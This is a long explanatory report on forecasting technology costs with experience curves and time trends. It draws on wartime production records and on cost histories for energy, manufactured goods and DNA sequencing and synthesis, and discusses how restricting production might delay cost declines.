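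Experts also tend to be overconfident. In Meng and colleagues' 2030 forecasts for ten energy technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than those from the laws. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts often find serious overconfidence, with the actual value falling outside the stated range too often.

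The laws did not do well in absolute terms, though. Every method in the 2019 comparison underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If so, the six results are not independent tests, because the same policies pushed several costs down together. Large computer models of the energy system have erred in the same direction, consistently overestimating the cost of renewables and underestimating their deployment, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, the study by Way and colleagues behind the decarbonisation scenarios used for solar power in 2050.

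A comparison made ten years earlier would have looked different. Nemet (2009) checked recent costs against earlier experience-curve forecasts and found wind within the expected range but solar outside it. Solar costs had been rising, partly because materials had become more expensive. Experts also sometimes expect too much progress. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Because forecasts have missed in both directions, a forecaster has no standard correction to apply to the next technology, and widening the forecast range is safer than shifting it.

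Unlike either law, experts can give a forecast when there is no record of past costs. The Italian climate research centre CMCC says in its summary of the comparison, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that expert opinion is often the only source available for emerging technologies. Many capabilities that governments consider restricting are in this position. A very short record adds little. With three or fewer yearly changes, the error formula gives no finite value for the expected squared error measured against the estimated volatility. A forecaster with so short a record has to borrow a volatility from similar technologies or rely on experts, and should widen any range the experts give.

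## Whether production itself makes costs fall

Hindcasts do not show whether extra production causes costs to fall, and so whether restricting manufacturing would delay the crossing date. To find out, economists have studied periods when production changed for reasons unrelated to cost, above all the Second World War.

### How an experience curve can appear without learning

Cheaper goods sell better, so falling costs can raise production instead of the other way round. Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* gives a hypothetical example in which the cost of solar panels falls by 20% every two years, regardless of how many have been made, and each 20% price cut doubles demand.

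| Year | Cost (1976 = 100) | Two-year output (megawatts) | Cumulative production (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1978 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1980 | 64 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1982 | 51 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Cost falls by exactly 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, a perfect experience curve. But if a government had closed every panel factory in 1976, making a panel in 1982 would still have cost 51.

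Real costs fluctuate, so Thompson used a simulation to test whether the same illusion appears in noisy data. As Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe it, cost in the simulation depended only on time and on random disturbances that persisted from one period to the next, while buyers responded to price. Regressions of cost on cumulative production still showed an effect of experience, although Thompson had not included one. Thompson accepts that the relation between cost and cumulative production is among the best documented in economics, but argues that economists have too little direct evidence to interpret it as learning by organisations.

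In most industries, production and time probably both matter. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out what an experience curve measures in that case. Let h be the exogenous trend, expressed as a yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. With w as the true effect of experience and r as the growth rate of cumulative production, the total yearly fall is

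μ = h + w·r

Production in turn depends on cost. Suppose demand grows at a rate d for reasons other than price, such as rising incomes, and each 1% fall in price adds about ε% to it. If prices follow costs, and output and cumulative production grow at the same rate, then

r = d + ε·μ

A forecaster who ignores the exogenous trend will take μ/r to be the effect of experience. Dividing the first equation by r shows what this ratio contains:

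μ/r = w + h/r

The measured exponent is therefore too high whenever costs also fall for other reasons. If w is 0.2, h is 0.06, d is 0.18 and ε is 1, the two equations give a μ of 0.12 and an r of 0.30. The measured exponent is then 0.4, twice the true one, and the apparent learning rate is 24% instead of 13%. If production stopped, Wright's law would predict no further fall in cost, but the cost would keep falling by about 6% a year.

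Nordhaus was worried about climate policy, where overestimating learning rates exaggerates the benefits of subsidizing a young technology. It also exaggerates the effectiveness of a restriction.

His exogenous trend, however, includes spillovers from other industries, the returns to research, economies of scale and fundamental inventions. Some of these would shrink along with production, since a smaller factory loses economies of scale and a firm without sales has less money for research. The 6% fall in the example would therefore continue only if all the causes in the trend carried on as before.

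The obvious remedy is to estimate w and h together, using both cumulative production and the date to explain cost, but the two usually rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. This is also why the combined formula forecast badly in the tests on 62 technologies. When Nordhaus added a time trend to experience curves for different industries, some of the estimated exponents changed by more than a factor of ten. Lafond and colleagues cite similar problems in energy research. Papineau studied renewable technologies in several countries and found that the effect of experience dropped sharply once the regression included a time trend. Söderholm and Sundqvist also found such drops, but only in some versions of their analysis. When they also included research spending, the time trend mostly absorbed the effect of research, and the estimate for experience stayed fairly stable.

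### American production in the Second World War

To separate the effect of experience on cost from the effect of time, a researcher needs production that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost. American production in the Second World War comes close to meeting this condition. Defence spending grew almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the United States made about two-thirds of the military equipment produced by the two sides. Orders followed events on the battlefield, so they rose quickly, levelled off and then fell.

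Price had little influence on how much the armed forces bought. In 1940 price was one of officials' twelve criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942 only three remained: fast delivery, saving the best facilities for the most difficult products, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "a war cannot be run like an industry". Many factories were also working near full capacity, which limited how far the government could shift orders to the cheapest supplier.

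Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of records:

- Monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series, of which 124 cover aircraft, five cover ships and 23, from Ford's archives, cover mostly motor vehicles.
- The unit costs of 523 military products, each at one early and one late date. Greenwald found the cost figures in a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives.
- Monthly indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department, from January 1942 to August 1945.

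In the monthly records, w is again the slope of cost changes against changes in cumulative production, both in logarithms, and the exogenous trend is the fall in cost that would remain in a month without production. For the 523 products, the equivalent estimates use the change between the two dates. Pooling many products helped because their production followed different paths.

| Records | w, ignoring time | w, allowing for a time trend | Share of the cost fall due to the exogenous trend |
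|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 0.25 | 0.22 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.10 | 0.06 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.19 | 0.11 | 54% |

As Nordhaus's algebra predicts, w is smaller in every row once the regression allows for time, but it does not collapse as it often does in peacetime data. The shares average about one half, and in the published version Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and exogenous progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

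The three results differ in strength. The unit-cost data cover the widest range of products and include all costs, and both effects are statistically clear, but with only two dates per product, the data show little about how costs changed in between. The labour records are much more detailed, but they measure hours instead of money, and a factory that buys more machinery needs fewer hours per unit even if nobody has learned anything. Thompson had earlier collected better data on machinery and buildings for the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers, and found that previous work had greatly overestimated how much the yards learned. The two-thirds share attributed to experience in the labour records is therefore probably too high for total cost.

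The contract prices are the weakest evidence. Lafond and colleagues left out the Quartermaster branch, which bought common goods such as clothing, because its prices rose. In a regression on experience and time alone, neither had a statistically significant effect for the other seven series. When each branch could have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, but the margin of error still included the original estimate.

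Nobody knows exactly how much of each product the country had made before the war. Lafond and colleagues estimated that factories had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, so in the unit-cost data they credited each model with earlier experience equal to 20% of its wartime output. Other assumptions often gave the exogenous trend a larger role, but only implausible ones raised its share above about 70%. Wartime research is harder to account for because it expanded rapidly and there are no monthly figures for each product. Its effect may have inflated the estimates for both experience and time.

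Taken at face value, the result implies that a complete halt to production would have prevented about half of the wartime fall in costs. But that share depends on how fast production was growing. In the unit-cost data, cumulative production grew by about 7% a month. If it had grown by 30% a year, with the same w and the same exogenous trend, experience would have accounted for only about a quarter of the fall, and a halt would have prevented only that quarter. The wartime trend may also have been unusual, because the whole economy was mobilising. In addition, the factories were mostly mass-producing fixed designs, whereas a modern product may go through many designs as it gets cheaper.

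Products also varied widely. In a 1945 study of shipbuilding, Searle found that rates of improvement differed more between yards than between types of ship built in the same yard, which suggests that management mattered. Lafond and colleagues advise checking a product's own history before trying to lower its cost by raising demand. Anyone planning to restrict a product should also check its history, because an average across war materiel may not fit that product.

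Ford began building the M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output fell steeply by the spring of 1944 and never returned to its peak, but the labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously. Labour per car stays close to a straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales. If it had depended on the current rate of output, it should have risen when output fell. Lafond and colleagues also found that monthly output had little or no effect in all three datasets once they allowed for experience and time.

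The M-20 case can't show whether experience or time was responsible, since both kept increasing after September 1943. It does suggest that a cut in output doesn't necessarily undo earlier progress. If a restriction arrives late, producers keep the low costs they have already reached.

### What happened inside the factories

Boeing's B-17 bomber is the main counterexample. Deliveries from the Seattle plant fell from 362 in March 1944 to 100 in December. Labour per airplane kept falling until August, but by December it had risen 39%, to 21,357 hours. Wright's law cannot explain this rise, because cumulative production never decreases. When Mishina added monthly output and other variables to the regression, the exponent for cumulative production shrank from 0.47 to 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

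Mishina then looked for what had made the plant so productive. New machinery was not the reason, because Boeing had made 96% of its wartime investment there by the end of 1942. Nor had individual workers become more skilled. Many of the experienced men had enlisted or become supervisors, and by early 1944 the plant employed about 16,000 women, most of whom had held a factory job for only a year or two. Design changes hadn't simplified the bomber either, as it kept gaining guns and other equipment.

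The main change was that work moved through the plant faster. Boeing had equipped the plant to make 75 airplanes a month, so it could make 362 only if each one took up floor space for less time. Work spent an average of 1.48 months in the plant in late 1942 and 0.48 months in 1944. The plant's tooling superintendent gave much of the credit to parts made accurately enough to fit without reworking during assembly. On this account, Boeing did learn, but it learned how to organise production, and the number of finished bombers is a poor measure of that learning.

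If the B-17 were typical, a cut in production would make the remaining units more expensive as well as slowing progress. Lafond and colleagues reply that Mishina's rejection of cumulative production does not generalise to their data. Boeing had also begun converting the Seattle plant to a newer bomber, the B-29, in April 1944, which may have disrupted work on the B-17. Hours can rise during a cutback, as they did in Seattle, but this case is not a strong enough reason to expect it.

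Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, objects instead to the claim that wartime demand was independent of cost. The armed forces tended to order from the aircraft plants they expected to deliver fastest, so a plant that was improving quickly would get more orders and therefore more experience. Ilzetzki finds clear signs of this reverse causation in standard learning-curve regressions. Lafond and colleagues concede that the prospect of repeat orders weakens their argument for individual firms. The problem affects their labour records most, because these largely cover aircraft made at particular plants.

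To avoid this problem, Ilzetzki used changes in strategy. Whether the country needed more bombers or more fighters in a given month depended on the war, and hardly at all on any one plant's efficiency. He therefore predicted demand at each production line from the output of other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. A 1% increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent in the average plant. Because he measured productivity in aircraft and took account of capital as well as labour, extra machinery can't easily explain the gain. This is some of the best evidence that production, or at least the demand for it, causes improvement.

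The gains were concentrated in plants already working close to their limits. In the year after demand increased, productivity grew 60% to 100% faster in plants that had started the war with high capacity utilisation. These plants could not simply add another shift, so they had more to gain from changing their methods. Many replaced made-to-order work with production lines and standard parts, and the busiest also sent more work to subcontractors and were better at limiting absenteeism.

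How much a restriction slows learning may therefore depend on what the government limits. A cap on sales leaves factories with spare capacity and little reason to improve. If the government instead caps the number of factories or machines while demand stays strong, the remaining plants face the sort of pressure that Ilzetzki associates with rapid progress. This is an inference, because Ilzetzki did not study restrictions.

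People can also learn from production after a factory has settled on its equipment. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) followed a car assembly plant and found that the average defect rate halved with each tenfold increase in cumulative production, a fall of about 19% per doubling. Clancy recounts one of the paper's examples, in which two neighbouring parts sometimes did not fit together. Workers and auditors traced the problem to variation in a moulded component, and a small change to the plastic fixed it. It is hard to see how anyone would have found this fault without building cars.

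The knowledge also spread to new workers. When the plant started a second line partway through the year, the new workers had a week of training and matched the original shift's defect rate on their first full day. Blocking production early prevents such discoveries, but a factory that has already made them can pass them on in days.

### Improvement without commercial production

A model by Auerswald, Kauffman, Lobo and Shell, as described by Clancy, suggests why experience curves are so common. It represents a production process as 100 steps. A firm changes steps at random and keeps any change that raises overall productivity. When each change also affects four other steps, costs roughly follow Wright's law for much of the technology's life. The firm's output is constant, so lower costs cannot be causing higher production. But constant output also means that cumulative production rises in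 step with time. Costs fall in the model because of experimentation, which may not require a factory if people can run the experiments in a laboratory.

In some fields, costs can evidently fall without commercial production. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies that became substantially cheaper or better while nobody was producing them commercially. The improvements came from deliberate research that created new materials, changed processes and made features smaller. Funk and Magee think these methods can continue to work after a product reaches the market, but they leave open how much the methods contribute compared with learning from production.

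They chose technologies that had improved, so their study does not show how often this happens. It does show that commercial production isn't always necessary, which matters for capabilities that a government restricts before anyone sells them. If no commercial units have been made, there is no cumulative production on which to base a Wright's law forecast, yet the cost of a laboratory version may be falling fast. A ban on manufacture and sale would not affect that laboratory research unless it also removed the money or the motive for it.

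*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) makes a broader case for time as the better predictor of performance. It compares performance with the date and with the number of patents in 28 areas of technology. In all 28, an exponential trend over time explained more than 70% of the variation in the logarithm of performance. A power law in patents, which is Wright's law with patents in place of production, explained less than half of the variation in nine of them.

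The effects of time and effort are easiest to separate in areas where patents did not grow exponentially. In a working paper with the same title, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) report that performance in these areas still followed Moore's law. They conclude that Moore's law better describes long-term progress across many designs, and that experience curves may be more relevant to a single design in one factory. This would help explain why the wartime records, which include many fixed designs made in particular plants, show such a clear effect of experience.

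If they are right, blocking one design would do little to the long-run trend, because progress would continue through other designs. But they had production figures for only one area, integrated circuits, so the comparison mostly tests patents. Patent counts are a crude measure of effort and can miss research that firms keep secret. A smooth trend also doesn't show that progress would have survived a ban, since none of the results come from areas where someone had deliberately stopped production.

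Some progress that looks exogenous may come from the equipment that producers buy. Lafond and colleagues cite Bahk and Gort's study of new plants, in which the effect of calendar time disappeared or even reversed once the age of the machinery was accounted for. If a factory buys newer machines each year, its costs fall over time even if its output never grows. Blocking the final product would not stop its makers' costs from falling in this way, but cutting off the supply of new machines might.

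Production and research are also connected. In *Learning by Doing*, Thompson (2010) reviewed the evidence and found that sustained productivity growth generally involves more than passive learning. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) studied a large maker of specialty chemicals. Lafond and colleagues report that, in this study, costs followed production most closely for products where the firm had run specific research projects to improve the process.

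Their explanation is that the value of such research depends on how many units a firm expects to make. Suppose a project costs $1 million and would save $1 on every unit. A firm that expects to make five million units will pay for it, but one that expects to make 100,000 will not. Costs then fall fastest for the products made in the largest quantities, even if nobody learns anything from making them.

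This means a restriction can slow the fall in costs in a way that Wright's law leaves out. Firms decide whether to do the research based on the sales they expect, so a ban they expect to last can end a project on the day the government announces it, before production has dropped. The project may continue if the firm expects the ban to be lifted in two years, or if the ban covers one country and the firm can sell in another. The loss of commercial sales also would not stop an army or a public laboratory that wants the capability for its own use.

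## Cost declines in energy, manufactured hardware and DNA technologies

Costs have fallen at very different rates in energy, manufactured hardware and DNA technologies. In each industry, some trends also held for years and then broke because of factors that neither law includes.

### Solar and wind power

In 1980, wind capacity cost less than a tenth as much to build per kilowatt as solar. By 2022 wind cost more, averaging $1,440 per kilowatt across countries against $985 for solar, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer. Solar modules and the rest of a solar installation have both become about 12% cheaper each year. Wind turbines have become only about 4% cheaper each year, and the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen on average in almost three decades of data.

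Size is a plausible reason. Manufacturers made wind power cheaper largely by building bigger turbines on taller towers, and a bigger turbine is harder to install. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, so installers could standardise their work and spread it over larger and larger solar farms.

When one part of a cost falls and another doesn't, the total falls more and more slowly. Suppose a turbine and its installation each cost 50, and only the turbine gets cheaper, by 4% a year. The total falls by 2% in the first year, but by less than 1% a year after three decades, because by then most of it is installation. A forecaster who extended the original 2% decline would predict a total below the cost of installation alone by year 35.

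Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore forecast that wind electricity will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually settle near a floor of $35, while the cost of solar continues to fall. When they repeated the forecast without the most recent data, they found no statistically significant conflict between it and what had happened. But the floor is an extrapolation, not a physical limit. Installation costs differ so much between countries that a slow decline could be hard to see, and a new way of erecting turbines could make costs fall faster.

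A world average can also be misleading for a particular buyer. The cost of solar electricity varies about tenfold between countries. About half of that variation (measured in logarithms) comes from a panel's annual output, which depends mainly on sunshine, and a quarter comes from the cost of borrowing. If costs fall 12% a year, a tenfold gap is equivalent to 18 years of progress. National installation costs drift back towards the world average over five to seven years, which Baumgärtner and Farmer interpret as learning that spreads between countries, but differences in sunshine remain.

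They also argue that China deserves little of the credit for cheap solar power. By their estimate, solar electricity became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005, before Chinese modules reached world markets in quantity, and another ten times cheaper after that. They attribute a factor of about five to China and divide it by the total factor of 10,000, which gives 0.05%. This understates China's part, because on the logarithmic scale that both laws use, a factor of five is about 17% of a 10,000-fold decline.

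### Why some designs improve faster than others

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers a more general reason for differences like the one between solar and wind. It derives the learning rate from a technology's design, using a simplified version of the model in which a firm tries random changes to a production process.

In their model, a product consists of components, and changing one component changes the costs of d components, including that one. At each attempt, an engineer picks a component at random and draws new costs for it and the other components it affects. The engineer keeps the change only if the combined cost of those components falls.

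The simplest case has d equal to 1 and new costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a component now costs c, the chance that a new version is cheaper is also c, and a successful version costs half as much on average. The expected saving per attempt is therefore

c × c/2 = c²/2

As the component gets cheaper, attempts to reduce its cost succeed less often and save less when they do. In the long run, its cost is inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so doubling the attempts halves the cost. If the number of attempts grows in proportion to production, this is Wright's law with an exponent of 1.

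When several components have to improve together, a lucky draw is much less likely. The exponent becomes

w = 1/(γd)

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component, and equals 1 in the simple case. With γ at 1, the learning rate is 50% when d is 1, about 21% when d is 3, and about 7% when d is 10. The number of components makes no difference to the long-run rate. What matters is how tightly they depend on each other.

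In real products, some components are linked to more parts than others, and the component that is hardest to improve eventually dominates the cost and determines how fast it falls. If there is only one such component, costs stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly, but if several are equally slow to improve, their chance improvements average out and the decline looks smooth.

Wind and solar seem to fit the model. A larger turbine needs a different tower, foundation and crane, whereas a more efficient panel can go on the same frame. But such explanations are easy to construct afterwards, and the model cannot yet be used to predict a learning rate for a new product. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that the number of links, d, depends on how finely someone divides the design, so a car described as a handful of systems has a different d from the same car described as thousands of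 parts. The model is more useful for choosing a comparison. A forecaster with no cost record for a modular device should use one from other modular devices.

### Power plants that became more expensive

In that model costs can only fall, because the engineer rejects every change for the worse. Real costs sometimes rise for decades.

McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed the average cost of coal power in the United States from 1882 to 2006. The cost of building a kilowatt of capacity fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. A forecaster in 1970 who extrapolated from almost seventy years of declining costs would have wrongly predicted a further decline over the next twenty. Pollution controls explain at least part of the rise. They also made coal capacity cleaner in 1990 than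 in 1970, so the costs in those two years are not for the same product.

Fuel costs for coal power stopped improving because plant efficiency reached a physical limit. The first plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. By 1960 the average was about 32%, and it has hardly moved since. Typical designs have a theoretical limit of around 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment cut that by about 30%, to roughly 32%. After efficiency stalled, fuel costs mostly followed the price of coal. Coal is a traded commodity, so if traders could foresee a fall in its price, they would sell until it had fallen. There is therefore no reason to expect a lasting trend in the price, and the cost of coal power has a floor that moves with the market.

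Nuclear power is the best-known case of costs rising as an industry gained experience. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) describe this as negative learning, with reactor costs increasing over time worldwide, although they cite evidence that South Korea reduced its own. Rising costs make the exponent w in Wright's law negative. If w is −0.1, each doubling of cumulative production raises the cost of a reactor by about 7%.

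A fitted exponent can be negative even when builders improve with practice, as Nordhaus's equation, μ = h + w·r, shows. If the true exponent w is 0.15 and cumulative production grows at a rate r of 0.2, learning lowers the logarithm of cost by 0.03 a year. If new safety requirements and other pressures raise it by 0.05 a year, the cost rises overall, and a naive fit that attributes the whole change to experience gives an exponent of −0.1. These numbers are invented, but the South Korean case suggests that rising costs are not inherent in reactors.

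The cost of a very large project is also unknown until someone has finished one. Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026) note in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* that early estimates for large industrial and nuclear projects predict the final cost poorly. The American government cancelled the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, an experimental fusion device, after its costs far exceeded estimates that outside reviewers had checked. No fusion power plants exist from which to measure a learning rate, so planners use the record of cost overruns on fission plants, particle physics laboratories and space missions. For a restricted capability that requires a huge one-off project, adjusting for past overruns is more sensible than applying Wright's law or Moore's law, and it will usually give a later date for when the capability becomes cheap.

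### Whose experience to count

Atouife and Jenkins studied electrolysis plants, which use electricity to split water and make hydrogen. They divided the cost into the stack (where the reaction happens), the supporting equipment, and the engineering and construction. The industry is too young to have reliable learning rates of its own, so they assumed them. They used 20% for stacks, similar to the rate for other mass-produced goods, because stacks are made in factories, and 10% for the other two.

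Their main result is that the forecast depends heavily on whose production counts as experience. There are two main types of stack. The chemical industry has long used the alkaline type, while the newer proton exchange membrane (PEM) type needs different materials and factories. The world has about 24 gigawatts of the two types combined, of which only about 1 gigawatt is PEM.

Halving a cost at a 20% learning rate takes 3.1 doublings of cumulative production, or growth to 8.6 times the starting level. If PEM makers learn only from PEM stacks, they reach that point at about 9 gigawatts, after customers have spent roughly $3 billion. If they learn equally from alkaline stacks, cumulative production has to grow from 24 gigawatts to more than 200, and customers spend about $60 billion. The wider pool of experience delays the halving because a larger starting total takes longer to double.

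Using Moore's law avoids the question, but a young industry has few past prices to fit the law to. A forecaster therefore has to make an assumption with either law, and it is worth trying several.

Geography raises the same issue. Atouife and Jenkins calculate that American builders who learned only from American projects would need to install about 54 gigawatts to bring costs other than the stack down to $1,000 per kilowatt. If they learned from projects everywhere, the world would need to install about 189 gigawatts, and the United States could wait for other countries to do it. Evidence is mixed on which assumption is more realistic. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that solar installation costs tend to converge between countries, but Atouife and Jenkins point out that the soft costs of rooftop solar, such as permits and labour, remain much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia.

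### Disk drives, laser diodes and bulk chemicals

Factory products have longer and cleaner records. The table gives estimates for six of them, calculated from Lafond and colleagues' data. Laser diodes are small semiconductor lasers, and carbon black is a powder that strengthens tyres.

| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Volatility (K) | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
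| Hard disk drives | 45% | 0.314 | 84% | 47% |
| Laser diodes | 25% | 0.202 | 128% | 17% |
| Methanol | 8% | 0.143 | 10% | 47% |
| Ethylene | 6% | 0.057 | 12% | 31% |
| Polystyrene | 6% | 0.086 | 24% | 11% |
| Carbon black | 1% | 0.016 | 5% | 17% |

Disk drives have the same learning rate as methanol, and laser diodes have the same learning rate as carbon black. The costs of disk drives and laser diodes fell faster because their production grew faster. Cumulative production doubled about every 14 months for disk drives, while methanol took more than seven years. It doubled in ten months for laser diodes and in fifteen years for carbon black.

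Falling costs probably caused part of the growth in disk production, because people find new uses for storage as it gets cheaper. A chemical plant that needs a tonne of methanol, by contrast, doesn't need ten tonnes when the price drops. Making more methanol would therefore not necessarily have made it cheap as quickly as disk storage.

The unit of measurement probably also matters. Disk drives are presumably measured by how much data they store, and engineers can fit more data onto the same disk. A tonne of plastic always needs at least a tonne of ingredients, so once the process wastes little, the price of those ingredients limits how far the price of plastic can fall, as the price of coal does for electricity. If this is right, a capability measured in information or precision can get cheaper much faster than one measured in weight.

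Technologies whose costs fall faster usually have more volatile costs, as Farmer and Lafond found, but the volatility is not proportional to the speed of decline. A typical yearly shock to the cost of disk drives equals about six months of normal progress, compared with about eleven months for ethylene and 21 months for methanol. The cost of a disk drive ten years ahead is therefore harder to predict than that of methanol, but the date when it will have fallen by half is easier to predict.

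Neither law does consistently better in this group. Wright's law leaves slightly more of the yearly changes unexplained for disk drives (0.364, against 0.314 for Moore's law) and for laser diodes (0.227, against 0.202). Like the wind turbine result, the laser diode result is awkward for Wright's law because production grew unevenly in both cases. The two laws mostly perform similarly for the bulk chemicals. Titanium sponge, the raw form of titanium metal, is an exception. Its output was erratic, and Wright's law does better, leaving 0.075 unexplained against 0.099 for Moore's law.

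### DNA sequencing and the jump of 2008

DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases. Sequencing means reading their order, and synthesis means building a chain in a chosen order. From 2001 to 2022, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the American agency that led the Human Genome Project, collected cost reports from the sequencing centres it funded. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the full series and its history. The table shows the estimated cost of sequencing one human genome. The underlying figures are not adjusted for inflation, according to Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023).

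| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% a year |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 82% a year |
| October 2011 to January 2015 | $7,743 | $3,970 | 19% a year |
| January 2015 to October 2015 | $3,970 | $1,245 | 69% in nine months |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 | $562 | 11% a year |

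Until October 2007 the figures came from Sanger sequencing, the method that had produced the first human genome. From January 2008 they came from second-generation machines, which read enormous numbers of short fragments at once. The cost fell by 95% in the twelve months after October 2007. The drop in 2015 came instead from centres running many new Illumina machines in parallel, using largely the same chemistry as before.

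A Moore's law forecast that extended the trend from October 2007 would have put the cost at about $1.3 million in October 2011, more than 160 times too high. The old trend would not have reached $7,743 until late 2023, so a forecast of when the cost would fall to that threshold would have been twelve years too late.

Applied to the six yearly changes up to October 2007, Farmer and Lafond's basic formula gives a standard error of a factor of about 1.6 for a four-year forecast. On a logarithmic scale, the actual error was around ten times as large, so even a generous error range would not have covered it. The formula is based on the assumption that future shocks will resemble past ones, which does not hold when the method changes.

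Extrapolating the new trend would have been just as inaccurate. The cost fell by a factor of more than 900 from October 2007 to October 2011. Another four years at that pace would have brought it to about $8 in October 2015, but the actual cost was $1,245. Fitting the whole record from 2001 gives about $185, which is nearly seven times too low.

The best warning of the jump came from information about sequencing machines rather than from the cost series. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say that from 2005, centres reported which machines they were running, and that NHGRI often gathered figures on new machines before they entered production. A forecaster who followed the machines would have known that a change was coming, but not how large it would be. For a restricted capability, it is therefore worth tracking the methods laboratories are testing as well as what the current method costs.

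The cost of reading a million bases of DNA fell about 4,400-fold between October 2007 and October 2011, several times more than the cost of reading a genome. The new machines produce short fragments, which are harder to put in order, so NHGRI's genome estimates assume that these machines read each genome 30 times, compared with six times for Sanger sequencing. The estimates also assume that scientists can line up the fragments against an existing human genome. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, a species without such a reference would need more reading, and the figures leave out quality control and most data analysis. The dog genome, published in 2005, cost about $30 million, at a time when NHGRI's estimate for a genome of that size was about $14 million.

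Lafond and colleagues dropped sequencing from their tests because, without production data, they could fit only Moore's law. But Wetterstrand and LoTempio give the cumulative output of the NHGRI centres, which allows a rough check of Wright's law. With each doubling of that output, the cost per base fell by about 40% up to October 2007, by 58% over the next four years, and by 40% from then until 2022. The corresponding yearly falls were 35%, 88% and 23%, so Wright's law looks much steadier. Fitted to the data up to October 2007 and given the centres' true later output, it would have overestimated the cost per base in October 2011 by a factor of about 30, compared with about 800 for Moore's law.

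But this comparison makes Wright's law look better than it is. The centres had fixed budgets, so a lower cost raised their output whether or not anyone had learned from producing more. Nobody in 2007 could have known how much the centres would go on to produce, because their output grew about 870-fold in four years as a result of the same fall in cost that the forecaster needed to predict. The centres also did only part of the world's sequencing.

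NHGRI's series stopped in 2022, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single curve will replace it, because different machines now produce data that differ in kind and value. Newer figures come from less neutral sources. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024) describes a move to genomes costing less than $100, but the company has an interest in reporting low costs, and its figures may leave out the labour and overheads that NHGRI counted. Rob Carlson, who has tracked DNA prices since 2000, based the sequencing figures in synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) on the UG 100, a machine that can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year.

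### The uneven fall in synthesis prices

The price of writing DNA has fallen more slowly than the price of reading it. Carlson (2022) published prices he had collected, mostly by telephoning people in the industry, for oligos (short strands of DNA) and for whole genes, which companies traditionally assembled from oligos.

| Year | Oligos, dollars per base | Genes, dollars per base |
|---|---|---|
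| 2003 | 0.15 | 4.00 |
| 2006 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2009 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 2017 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Over these 14 years the price of oligos fell by about 8% a year and that of genes by about 32% a year. Gene prices fell by only 17% a year between 2009 and 2014, and in February 2014 Carlson wrote on his website, synthesis.cc (2014), that DNA prices had "stopped falling precipitously". Over the next three years the price of a gene fell by a factor of more than seven. Extending the 2009–2014 trend to 2017 would have led to a forecast of about 8 cents per base, four times the actual price.

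Carlson suspected that oligos would not get much cheaper unless someone found a way to replace the human labour or the chemistry that the whole industry used. He was right up to 2017, by which time the price had fallen only from 6 cents to 5.

By then a base in a finished gene cost less than a base in the oligos that companies had once used to build it. Either sellers were losing money or they had changed their method, and there is evidence of both. Companies can now assemble genes from oligos made in tiny volumes on arrays, instead of in larger volumes on columns. In the 2025 update on synthesis.cc, Carlson reported industry estimates of $0.00001 to $0.001 per base for array oligos. He found the figures difficult to pin down, and the hundredfold range is too wide to be much use in a forecast.

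The other explanation is a problem for any forecast that uses prices in place of costs. Carlson says companies have often sold synthetic DNA for less than it cost them to make, and many went bankrupt or became part of larger firms. He expects that prices may occasionally rise, when sellers can no longer afford the losses or have fewer competitors. A crossing date calculated from such prices is right for someone who can buy from these sellers while the low prices last, but too early for someone who would have to make the DNA alone.

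Carlson also suggests why the DNA synthesis business has struggled. Better chips have needed more transistors, so electronics sales have driven up transistor production. By contrast, a company that has finished designing a biological product needs only one copy of the DNA, because cells can copy it billions of times. Demand for synthesis has grown, but prices have fallen about as fast, and he estimates that the industry's revenue barely increased in the decade before 2022. That leaves little money for the research that might produce the next synthesis method.

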